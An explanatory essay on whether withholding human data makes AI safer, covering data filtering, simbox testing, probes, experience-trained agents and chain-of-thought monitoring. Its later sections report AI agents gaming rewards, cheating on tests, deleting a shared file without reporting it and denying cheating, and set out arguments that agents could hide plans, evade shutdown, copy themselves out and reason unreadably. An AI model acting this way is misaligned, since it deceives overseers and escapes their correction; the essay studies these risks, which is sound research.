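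Observation would be most useful for finding bad designs. If an agent repeatedly robbed or killed weaker agents as soon as it could, developers would have good reason not to release it, and they would have discovered the problem without endangering anyone. They could also compare designs and see whether agents became more or less cooperative as they grew more capable.

Good behaviour would be harder to interpret. An agent that betrays its weaker neighbours 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of sparing them in all of 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the real world resembles the tests. KataGo's worst failures came in positions it had rarely met, and an agent released from a simulation would constantly meet unfamiliar situations.

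The size of the simulated world is another limitation. *Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic but critical assessment of Cannell's proposal, suggests that a simulated village might be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopath. Finding out how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society and much more computing power. The agent may also be less ambitious in a small world than it would be in ours. But if the simulated universe appears vast, the agent may try to build something that the computer can't simulate, and could then discover that its world is artificial.

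Repeated testing also creates a selection problem, as repeated reviews of a transit design do. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes expects that developers can train flagrant lying and cheating out of systems like OpenAI's o3, because both are easy to detect and penalise. Developers of a simbox could correct open cruelty similarly. But if they kept changing the design until an agent passed, they might select one that was kind, or one that was cruel only in situations they had not thought to test. Cannell would also have judges inspect the agents' thoughts, but the review questions whether anyone could understand the thoughts of an agent that had never learned a human language.

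The proposal also conflicts with the aim of keeping an AI ignorant of minds. To be kind to its neighbours, an agent has to work out what they want, and Cannell wants it to become good at this. The more closely the neighbours resemble people, the more we learn from the test about how the agent would treat us. But the agent also learns more that it could use to manipulate us, even if it has never heard of human beings.

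## Whether a capable system can be kept ignorant of people

Ignorance of people makes a system safer only while the system remains ignorant. A developer can leave human text out of the training data, but a useful system still has to take problems from people and return answers, and these exchanges contain some information about the people involved.

### Four ways for knowledge to get in

Tasks carry traces of whoever wrote them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that on a multiple-choice test of biology that could be relevant to weapons, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. A system could learn this quirk of the question writers without learning any biology. Such traces matter if they help a system earn reward, or if the system is capable enough to notice them and has some reason to look. Even then, knowing that people tend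 to make correct answers longer is very different from knowing what would persuade them. Developers can also remove most of these traces by having a program generate the tasks, as AlphaGeometry's designers did.

Notation and hardware reflect human choices too. People probably write numbers in base ten because they have ten fingers, but a system could work this out only if it already suspected that its designers had bodies and used them to count. To learn anything from its hardware, a system would have to observe it, for example by timing its own calculations.

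Much more information about people can reach a system while it is in use. An engineer who asks for a staircase has to specify the height of a step, and a company that wants help with a machine may upload the manual. This matters if the system can learn from its input without further training and nobody removes the human material first. TabPFN, for example, could predict how borrowers behave given only a bank's records.

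A system might also investigate people deliberately. To do so, it would need a goal that more knowledge or resources would help it reach, a way to observe or act outside its task, and enough time before anyone stopped it. AlphaGo Zero had none of these, since it could observe only Go positions and act only by choosing moves. A system that ran laboratory equipment or searched the internet could have both the outside access and the time.

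### How little data might be enough

A 2008 short story by Yudkowsky makes the strongest case that small leaks are enough for a capable system to learn about people. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and people realise that the changes form a message. It lasts about six weeks and contains four million bits, or half a megabyte. Further messages arrive every ten years. Human scientists work out the physics of the senders' universe, then the senders' psychology, and finally trick them into building tiny machines that give humanity control. The humans represent an AI that thinks much faster than its makers, who are represented by the senders.

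The story illustrates how much a small amount of evidence can reveal. Each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average, so n bits can single out one possibility among 2ⁿ. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify any living person, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Yudkowsky argued that human scientists learn far less from their data than this limit allows. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

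However, the bits have to be relevant. Bayes' rule gives the effect of data d on the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

P(A | d) / P(B | d) = [P(d | A) / P(d | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose a system tries to infer from its puzzles whether its designers check its work carefully. If they would set the same puzzle either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the system learns nothing about their checking from that puzzle, however intelligent it is. If designers who check carefully are twice as likely to set each puzzle as those who don't, 20 independent puzzles multiply the odds of careful checking by 2²⁰, or about a million. Weak evidence can therefore add up quickly, although puzzles from the same designers tend to share quirks and so are not independent.

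The falling apple example has the same problem. Three frames may be enough to show that the apple accelerates, but they hardly show that gravity weakens with distance, and Newton's simpler theory explains the motion equally well. The theoretical limit also assumes an ideal reasoner that considers every computable explanation, which no real computer can do. And the humans in the story have a great advantage because they already understand physics, evolution and what it is like to deal with other minds.

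Actual systems have learned far less efficiently. KataGo still misapplied a rule of Go after playing millions of games under that rule, and the model that Cowsik and colleagues trained on the output of programs could barely predict English text.

But systems that already have related knowledge can learn a surprising amount from very little data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in otherwise English documents. A system that has never read human language would probably struggle to learn about people from stray clues, but one that has read many physics textbooks might need very few.

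### What happens when developers remove a subject

Data filtering provides the nearest experimental evidence. Researchers train a language model without text on one subject and test what it still knows.

O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter rejected any document with at least two terms from a list. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which used a small language model to select documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for removal. Rathi and Radford removed medical text but tried to keep the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so that they could remove a medical sentence from a useful document and keep the rest.

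| | Weapons-related biology | Weapons of four kinds | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | "Medium", with no number given | 61 million to 1.8 billion weights |
| Score on the removed subject | Fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, where chance is 25% | Fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | Close to chance on two medical exams |
| Effect on other subjects | Average score fell from 56.1% to 55.5% | No significant loss | Slight loss in biology, none noticeable elsewhere |
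| Further training on the removed subject | Resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens | Not tested | Needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model whose knowledge was suppressed after pretraining |
| Use of the information when given it | Answered questions well | Not tested | Not tested |

The first score in the table comes from a test in which the model rated each possible answer separately. When O'Brien and colleagues showed it all the options together, it scored 35.4%, compared with 43.0% without filtering. They had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33% reduction because they count only points above chance, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8.

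Rathi and Radford also found that their largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead of tokens, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing power.

These effects are large, but reversing them can take little further training. The 10,000 steps of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' test took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text their filtered models needed to predict new medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about a billion weights, trained on about 20 billion tokens in total, needed 100,000 tokens of medical text after document filtering, roughly the length of a novel, and 230,000 after token filtering.

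The teams measured different things, which probably explains much of why one model stayed ignorant for 300 million tokens and the other for only a hundred thousand. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge. The other team measured how well its model predicted medical articles, which also depends on vocabulary and style, and a model can pick those up quickly. The faster figure is a warning for efforts to keep a system ignorant of people, because even a rough idea of how people talk and react could be useful to a manipulator.

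Glarou and Jaggi slowed the recovery. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. This is still only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training.

Filtering the training data doesn't help if someone later gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading a short passage, and the filtered models did well when given the passage. Circuit breaking, a further stage of training that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented models from using the passage in this way. But no defence worked when the team both trained the model on the subject and gave it the passage. Similarly, a system that had never learned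 about people could use a description of its operator in its instructions.

### Why people are harder to remove than medicine

A filter needs a way to recognise the material it should remove. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the list contained about 6,000 terms relatively unique to the subject, and that around 90% of documents passed. No such list exists for people. A filter could reject every document containing "persuade" or "jealous", but a physics textbook would still show what its author expects readers to find confusing, and a repair manual would still show which mistakes people make.

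Even a narrow subject is difficult to define. Chen and colleagues tested their filters on artificial documents, and the most accurate one relied on written instructions to a large language model. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained without any filtering. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Deciding whether a document teaches a model about people would be much harder.

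Filtering out knowledge of people would also remove far more useful text. In the medical experiments, the damage outside medicine was greatest in biology, the most closely related subject. Knowledge of people is closely related to nearly everything people write about, including the reasons for building a bridge or testing a drug.

Suppose a tenth of the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used revealed something about people. A filter that caught 99% of those tokens would still miss 550 million, the equivalent of several thousand novels. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and that filtering works less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. Much of what a model learns about people is general. For example, it can learn from millions of unrelated conversations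 that people dislike being insulted.

Text about people is also easier to obtain than text about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of collecting good weapons-related text could become an important barrier to restoring that knowledge. They note that the documents and questions they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. Someone who wanted to teach a system about people could use any novel or internet forum.

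*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which training concentrates unwanted knowledge in a small part of the network, which developers then delete. They can keep a complete version for trusted users. But the method works only if they can separate the unwanted knowledge from the rest. In a model trained on ordinary text, knowledge of people probably helps with so many predictions that deleting it would severely weaken the model.

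Developers who want a system to be truly ignorant of people would therefore do better to leave ordinary human text out of its training data entirely. The filtering experiments still matter for such a system because they show how quickly a capable model may learn a subject once somebody provides the text.

### When the system is much more capable than people

As Shah pointed out, a system's ignorance of people may protect them if the system is slightly superhuman but fail if it is far stronger. More energy, materials and computing power help with almost any goal, so a strong system that had goals might explore its surroundings, discover people and learn about them before anyone noticed.

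Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever, and that people would eventually need AI that understood human values. The system would only have to remain safe while it did some particularly valuable work. The argument from scale is therefore strongest against ignorance as a permanent safeguard. If the safeguard is temporary, the system has to stay ignorant until the work is done, but nobody knows how to estimate how long the ignorance would last or how long the work would take.

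The experiments give mixed evidence on whether filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. But Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed 130,000 tokens to recover at 113 million weights and only 100,000 at a billion. With active suppression, recovery became harder as the models grew. All of these models are very small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit could eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few examples a filter misses.

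Hubinger describes a way for the restriction to fail even if the system never models people. Suppose engineers ask a STEM AI for software to control a telescope. It might design a program that learns from experience, and the engineers might connect that program to cameras and the internet. The program could then learn about the astronomers, even if inspectors confirmed that the STEM AI modeled only optics and mathematics. The same thing could happen inside a single system if part of it began to run its own learning process.

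Hubinger suggests two remedies. Developers could prevent the system from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could ensure that any such search was directed only at the immediate answer and not at its later effects. Both would require inspection methods that developers don't have, though Hubinger hopes the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce.

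Reasoning about agents in general could also be enough for deception. A system could conclude from game theory alone that whoever runs it may switch it off if its behaviour looks threatening, and decide to hide its plans. Garrabrant was unsure whether any very powerful system could avoid this kind of reasoning. If none could, developers could not forbid such reasoning without giving up the capability they wanted.

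Such reasoning is probably more useful in conflict than in persuasion, much as the Diplomacy program DORA could beat people one on one but lacked the conventions it needed to cooperate. A system could probably use it to infer that it should win its operators' trust, but not which words would win it. The system could still try different messages and learn from the replies, so developers would also have to limit how often it could experiment on its operators.

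### Checking for ignorance

Researchers look for knowledge inside a neural network with a *probe*, a simple formula that tries to read a concept from the network's internal numbers. McGrath and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero's chess network in 2022. For a position x, let z(x) be the numbers in one layer of the network and c(x) the value of a human concept, such as one player's advantage in pieces. The probe's weights w and constant b minimise

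Σ [c(x) − w·z(x) − b]² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first term is the probe's error, summed over many positions. The second keeps most of the weights at zero, so the probe uses only a few of the network's numbers. If the formula then predicts the concept in new positions, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

McGrath and colleagues looked for many concepts in AlphaZero's network, across its layers and stages of training. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but as it trained, many concepts that human players use became readable in its network, including the balance of pieces and threats of checkmate. This shows that a network can arrive at human ideas without human data when those ideas are useful for its task. These concepts are about chess and aren't evidence that AlphaZero understood people, but a network that benefited from predicting people might develop ideas about them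 in the same way.

Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that people didn't already have. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then all did better on new puzzles. With so few players, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how well such concepts can be taught, but it suggests that AlphaZero's network contained useful concepts that no list of human concepts would have included.

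It would be hard to certify that a system is ignorant of people, because finding no human concept would show only that a particular probe had found nothing on particular inputs. If probes for "belief", "fear" and "trust" all found nothing, the system might still predict its operators using concepts that nobody had named. It might also store a familiar concept in a way that a simple formula can't read. Developers would also need inputs on which the system would use a model of people. A system that had only ever controlled plasma might have no such inputs, even if it could form such a model.

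Probes can also give false alarms. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered models could, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models had probably learned to recognise unfamiliar words without understanding them. Similarly, a probe might show that a system can tell when a text is about people, even if the system knows almost nothing about them.

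Another check is to train a copy of the system on human data and measure how quickly it learns. Rapid progress would suggest that it already knew a good deal. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who consider resistance to this kind of training good evidence that a model really lacks an ability. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that slow learning can have another cause. Language models calculate how strongly two pieces of text are related by multiplying two lists of numbers, q and k. Making every number in q ten times larger and every number in k ten times smaller leaves the result unchanged, because

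(10q)·(k/10) = q·k

Rewriting a model's weights without changing its answers can still change how it responds to further training. After a change of this general kind, an unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment gave exactly the same answers as before, but it learned the subject that had been filtered out of the other models' data more slowly than a filtered model did. A developer who used learning speed to test for ignorance could therefore mistake a knowledgeable model for an ignorant one.

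The same paper points out that complete filtering makes the mutual information between the removed documents D and the final weights θ zero, I(D; θ) = 0. This means the model learned nothing from those documents, but it may still know about their subject, because it could have learned the same things from other documents.

For a system trained from scratch, a complete record of its inputs is better evidence than any of these tests. AlphaGo Zero received only Go positions and results, so we can conclude without a probe that it contains no information about human fears. Such a record is less reassuring once a system also receives engineers' requests and manuals, which a developer would have to restrict to keep the system ignorant of people.

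## Dangers that remain or grow when human data is left out

Even if a developer could certify that a system knows nothing about people, the system might not be safe. It couldn't plan to deceive anyone, but it would also have no reason to care about people. The danger is greater with agents that learn by acting among people, because they could come to understand people without learning to behave like them.

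### Rewards that come from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI developers have nearly used up the human data that could improve a strong system, and that future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. Such agents could still start from some human data. AlphaProof, one of the paper's examples, began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more.

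The rewards would also change. Much of a chatbot's reward now comes from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits an agent to ideas that its judges already appreciate. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens afterwards. For example, an agent that suggests a cake recipe would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, not from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Rewards could also come from exam results, profits or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

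Different users want different things, so a second neural network would turn each user's goal into a reward. If someone asked to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The network would then adjust this combination according to how satisfied the user was. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels but give no formula. A simple version would be

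r_w = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are measurements and the weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each one counts. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most r_w. At the upper level, the second network looks for the weights that lead to the most satisfied user. Suppose the agent persuades someone to walk 30,000 steps a day and sleep for only four hours. When the user complains, the network reduces the weight on steps and increases the weight on sleep.

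Silver and Sutton expect this to make agents safer in some ways. An agent that kept learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward a little at a time. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole planet. Silver and Sutton think that people's concern could lead to a change in the reward long before that happened. But they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee *alignment*, meaning that an AI system pursues the goals people intend. They also accept that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

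### Why such an agent might be indifferent to people

Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. But he expects such agents to be indifferent to people by default, and to deceive them whenever it benefits the agents.

The argument begins with an agent that sees a man called Ahmed queue and get an ice cream. The agent learns that Ahmed wanted ice cream and that queuing is a way to get some, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Most people would react differently, because they have innate drives to fit in and to copy people they like. Understanding other minds doesn't provide these drives. A hunter, for example, tries to work out what an animal wants without wanting to copy it or fit in with it.

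Language models acquire humanlike behaviour through pretraining, which trains them to produce what a person would have written next, so what a model observes turns directly into what it does. Byrnes therefore considers a chatbot's friendliness to be real, though limited, evidence that it isn't secretly hostile. A reinforcement learning agent lacks this link. It sees people's actions through its sensors but controls its own actions through separate commands, and it will copy people only if its past rewards have trained it to.

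Any concern for people would therefore have to come from the reward, and Byrnes argues that an agent could earn all the rewards Silver and Sutton suggest by doing harm. It could increase a user's step count by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. It could improve a user's Spanish results by bribing the examiner. If the reward included the user's feedback, the agent could use threats to make it positive. The second network wouldn't solve this, because it only chooses the weights. If the highest-scoring policy is harmful for every set of weights, the network has no safe set to choose.

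Harmless specification gaming has already happened in simulated worlds. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent was supposed to follow the course, but the game also gave points for hitting targets. The agent learned to collect points by spinning in circles while its boat was on fire. If finishing the race earned 1,000 points and each five-second circle earned 50, for example, circling would earn more points after 100 seconds. Developers can fix this by rewarding the boat for passing checkpoints along the course, or by removing the targets.

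Byrnes expects this cycle of training, watching and correcting to work for a good while, then fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its developers to switch it off could plan around that, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It could hide its intentions and copy itself to other computers, and until it acted, it would look like a successful product. This is called a treacherous turn, and an agent with long experience of people would know enough about them to attempt one.

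Even a perfect reward might not prevent this. An agent that plans ahead usually compares its options using a learned estimate, V(s), of the future reward it can expect from a situation s. A common training rule corrects the estimate after each action:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The correction comes only after the agent has acted. If V is too high for escaping to an outside computer, the agent will already have escaped by the time a bad reward corrects the estimate.

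Byrnes uses addictive drugs to illustrate the difference between the estimate and the reward. The brain would reward taking such a drug, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. This is good for them, but an agent that could alter its own rewards in this way would be very hard to control.

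### The best replies

In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that an AI whose overall goal was to support human well-being would change its behavior as soon as making paperclips began to cause distress, though he added that this still needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replied that an agent could also reduce signs of distress by forcing people to hide them or by altering the people. Silver's answer depends on a measure of well-being that stays accurate even when a very capable agent tries to raise it, and nobody has written one. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists but doesn't know what it is.

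Another possibility is to reward only short-term results, such as an improvement in fitness over the next hour. An agent would then have much less to gain from a long campaign to take control. Byrnes accepts that this could help, but points out that it gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader argued that developers will have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable agents. AlphaZero became superhuman at games in which it could hardly cheat, but an AI trained to do research could earn its reward by writing papers that merely looked good, and it would then stop getting better at research. If this is right, commercial pressure to build capable agents would also push developers to solve part of the alignment problem.

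Byrnes answered with the example of a reward button. The owner tells an agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has been in the bank for some time. People can often judge a result without knowing how to produce it, just as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry. So the agent could become very profitable while its only goal was to have the button pressed, and then seize the button once it was able to.

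The commenter objected that waiting for people to check results would be slow and expensive, and that "earn a billion dollars" has as many loopholes as "support human well-being". The button may therefore work less well than Byrnes supposes, but neither point shows that a profitable agent would have to care about people.

Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about whether AI could solve the problem by doing alignment research. Byrnes thinks the button's owner would reward research that seemed convincing, whether or not it was correct, since experts have disagreed for years about which alignment ideas work. The commenter thinks that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and saw this as their main disagreement.

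Another commenter focused on how capable AI will be when the usual corrections stop working. If they fail early, companies will have to invest in better methods, and by the time of a later failure, AI may already have automated alignment research. The worst case is in between, when AI can automate research into more powerful AI but can't yet be trusted with alignment research. According to a further reply, early failures probably wouldn't help, because companies have continued to release systems with known weaknesses.

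Another objection is that training may produce a set of habits and aversions, as human values often seem to be, rather than an agent that pursues reward. A mathematician, for example, would probably refuse a drug that gave the feeling of having proved a great theorem. Byrnes replied that it makes little difference whether an agent is ruthless because it is thinking about its reward or because ruthlessness has come to seem natural. This reply holds only if the reward favoured ruthlessness, so it depends on the earlier argument that every proposed reward can be gamed.

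Nobody has yet built an agent capable enough to test these predictions. They matter much less for narrow systems, because a protein predictor has no concern for people but can't act in the world. The argument applies to agents that plan far ahead and do act in the world, which is the kind Silver and Sutton want to build. Without human data, these agents wouldn't pick up the habit of imitating people, but they would still learn from experience how people think.

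### Whether human text makes a model safer

If imitation protects people, the effect should depend on what a model imitates. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by changing the text about AI in language models' training data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added about 1% artificial documents to the ordinary text. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

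The team then gave the models 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option before any post-training.

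| Text used in pretraining | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would pick the harmful option half the time, so the first and third models had only a weak preference, if any. Good examples had a much larger effect, including on questions the documents didn't cover. The effect persisted after identical post-training: when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

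Bad examples had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the harmful option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

These questions measure what a model expects an AI assistant to choose, which may differ from what it would do during a long task. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary human text is far from the safest text to learn from. It also shows that developers can influence a language model's behaviour with descriptions of good conduct, which they could not do with a system that doesn't understand language.

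Tests of cheating show how much behaviour can vary among models that all learned from human text. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. A run counts as cheating if, for example, the agent tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report this. The table combines results from the tracker with others that 东方财富网, a Chinese financial news site, reported in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

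| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Learning from human text doesn't prevent cheating by itself. Later training, including reinforcement learning, probably explains much of the difference, but the tracker doesn't separate the causes. A low rate in one set of tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in others. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

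Imitation can also spread bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' work. In the first round, before there was anything to see, 33% cheated after learning that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

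Agents that had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% for the rest). Vaid shows that agents copy one another, but not that they learned to do so from human text. Even so, the results weaken the idea that imitation reliably protects against bad behavior, because an agent that copies others will behave well only if they do.

None of this refutes Byrnes, who claims only that human text makes a model's kindness more believable, not that it makes the model safe. A direct test would compare a language model with an equally capable agent trained without human data, but no such agent exists.

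### Reasoning that people can read

Human text also helps safety by making a model's reasoning readable. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that people or other AI systems can read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In the storage example, the agent's written reasoning might show whether it knew that another team needed the file, while a record of its actions would show only that it deleted the file.

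A system trained from scratch has no human language in which to reason. A Go player can follow the moves that AlphaGo Zero considered in its search, but the network's reasons for preferring one position to another exist only as numbers. People can inspect Minimo's proofs line by line, but they can't tell from them why it chose to prove those theorems. Developers of a more general system would have to rely on probes and similar tools, which can miss concepts that nobody thought to look for.

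Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought and expect agents to discover better ones. They acknowledge that this could make agents harder to interpret. An agent that began by reasoning in human language could therefore come to reason in ways people can't read if its training rewarded only results.

Written reasoning was never a complete record, and the advantage it gives is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested new models before their release and found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). One is models' need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working,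 while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

Better pretraining seems to be one cause. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing anything down. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

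where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces. So the training that gives a model a readable language can also, as it improves, reduce the model's need to use that language.

The same team found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described models' poor control as reassuring. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties AISI tracks were weakening faster than they had expected.

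The gap in readability between language models and systems trained from scratch is therefore narrowing, but only because language models are becoming harder to read. Readable reasoning remains an argument for training on human text as long as models write down much of their thinking, and nobody knows how long that will last.

### Harm that needs no knowledge of people

Some dangerous work has nothing to do with people. For example, a developer could ask an AI system to look for mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. A system that could find one today would probably have been trained on human data, since even the OpenAI model that found the exponent of matrix multiplication almost certainly learned from human text. But the task itself doesn't require a model of people.

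Much of cryptography relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, and finding those two factors from 3,233 takes only a little longer, but factoring a number with hundreds of digits can take impractically long. Someone who finds a shortcut for the hard direction may be able to read private messages without knowing anything about the people who wrote them.

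A program can often check whether such a shortcut works, so reinforcement learning with an outcome reward is well suited to finding one. The search would also be an acceptable task for a STEM AI because it is pure mathematics. Even if inspectors confirmed that the system had thought only about numbers, its answer could still endanger banks and hospitals.

A system that knew nothing about people would also be unable to warn them, because it wouldn't know that anyone depended on the calculation being hard. The developers would have to recognise the danger themselves, and they might not. OpenAI, for example, didn't notice that its model's work on matrix multiplication had also settled an old question about circuits.

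Silver and Sutton suggest that the physical world may slow dangerous progress, because a new drug still needs real trials however quickly an AI designs it. The need for physical work also offers some protection against chemical weapons like those the drug-discovery program generated, since somebody would have to make them. It offers much less protection against a mathematical attack, which may need only a computer.

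Hubinger warned that a STEM AI could cause powerful technology to advance faster than alignment. The system might design better computer chips or find faster algorithms, but it would be little help in working out how to align AI with human values. Other developers could then use those chips and algorithms to train more powerful AI systems with no restrictions on what they learn about people.

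## Whether the restriction is competitive

Developers who kept a system ignorant of people would compete with developers who didn't. If the restricted system cost far more to train or could do far less, customers and investors would choose its competitors, and the most powerful AI systems would still understand people. Hubinger's tests of training competitiveness and performance competitiveness cover these two possibilities, respectively.

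### Learning to reason without a teacher

Shah doubted that the restricted approach would pass the training test. A system that can't learn general reasoning from people has to discover it through something like evolution. In the 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Shah argued that learning it from people is so much easier that it will probably be the best approach in most cases. Shah would have bet against the restricted approach producing a system that reasons well about science in general, although AlphaFold had shown that a system could do some science without a model of humans.

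Shah argued that each piece of good decision-making that developers supply speeds up the search for the rest. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a hint at each step rules out half of the options. Together, the hints reduce the number of possible proofs by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Human text contains an enormous number of such hints.

Garrabrant replied that developers could build in what they know about good decisions without training on records of people, and wasn't sure human habits added much to the theory of how an ideal reasoner would decide. Shah disagreed, though not confidently. The experiments mostly support Shah on open-ended tasks. AlphaStar did worse than StarCraft II's "Very Easy" opponent when DeepMind trained it without human games, and Minimo got only as far as textbook exercises, although both tests used little computing power.

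David Silver takes nearly the opposite view. Fortune reports that he was known as one of the most dogmatic supporters of reinforcement learning and argued that nothing else could produce AI that would one day surpass human knowledge. According to The Decoder, he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on that knowledge. On this view, human data speeds up early progress but limits how capable a system can become.

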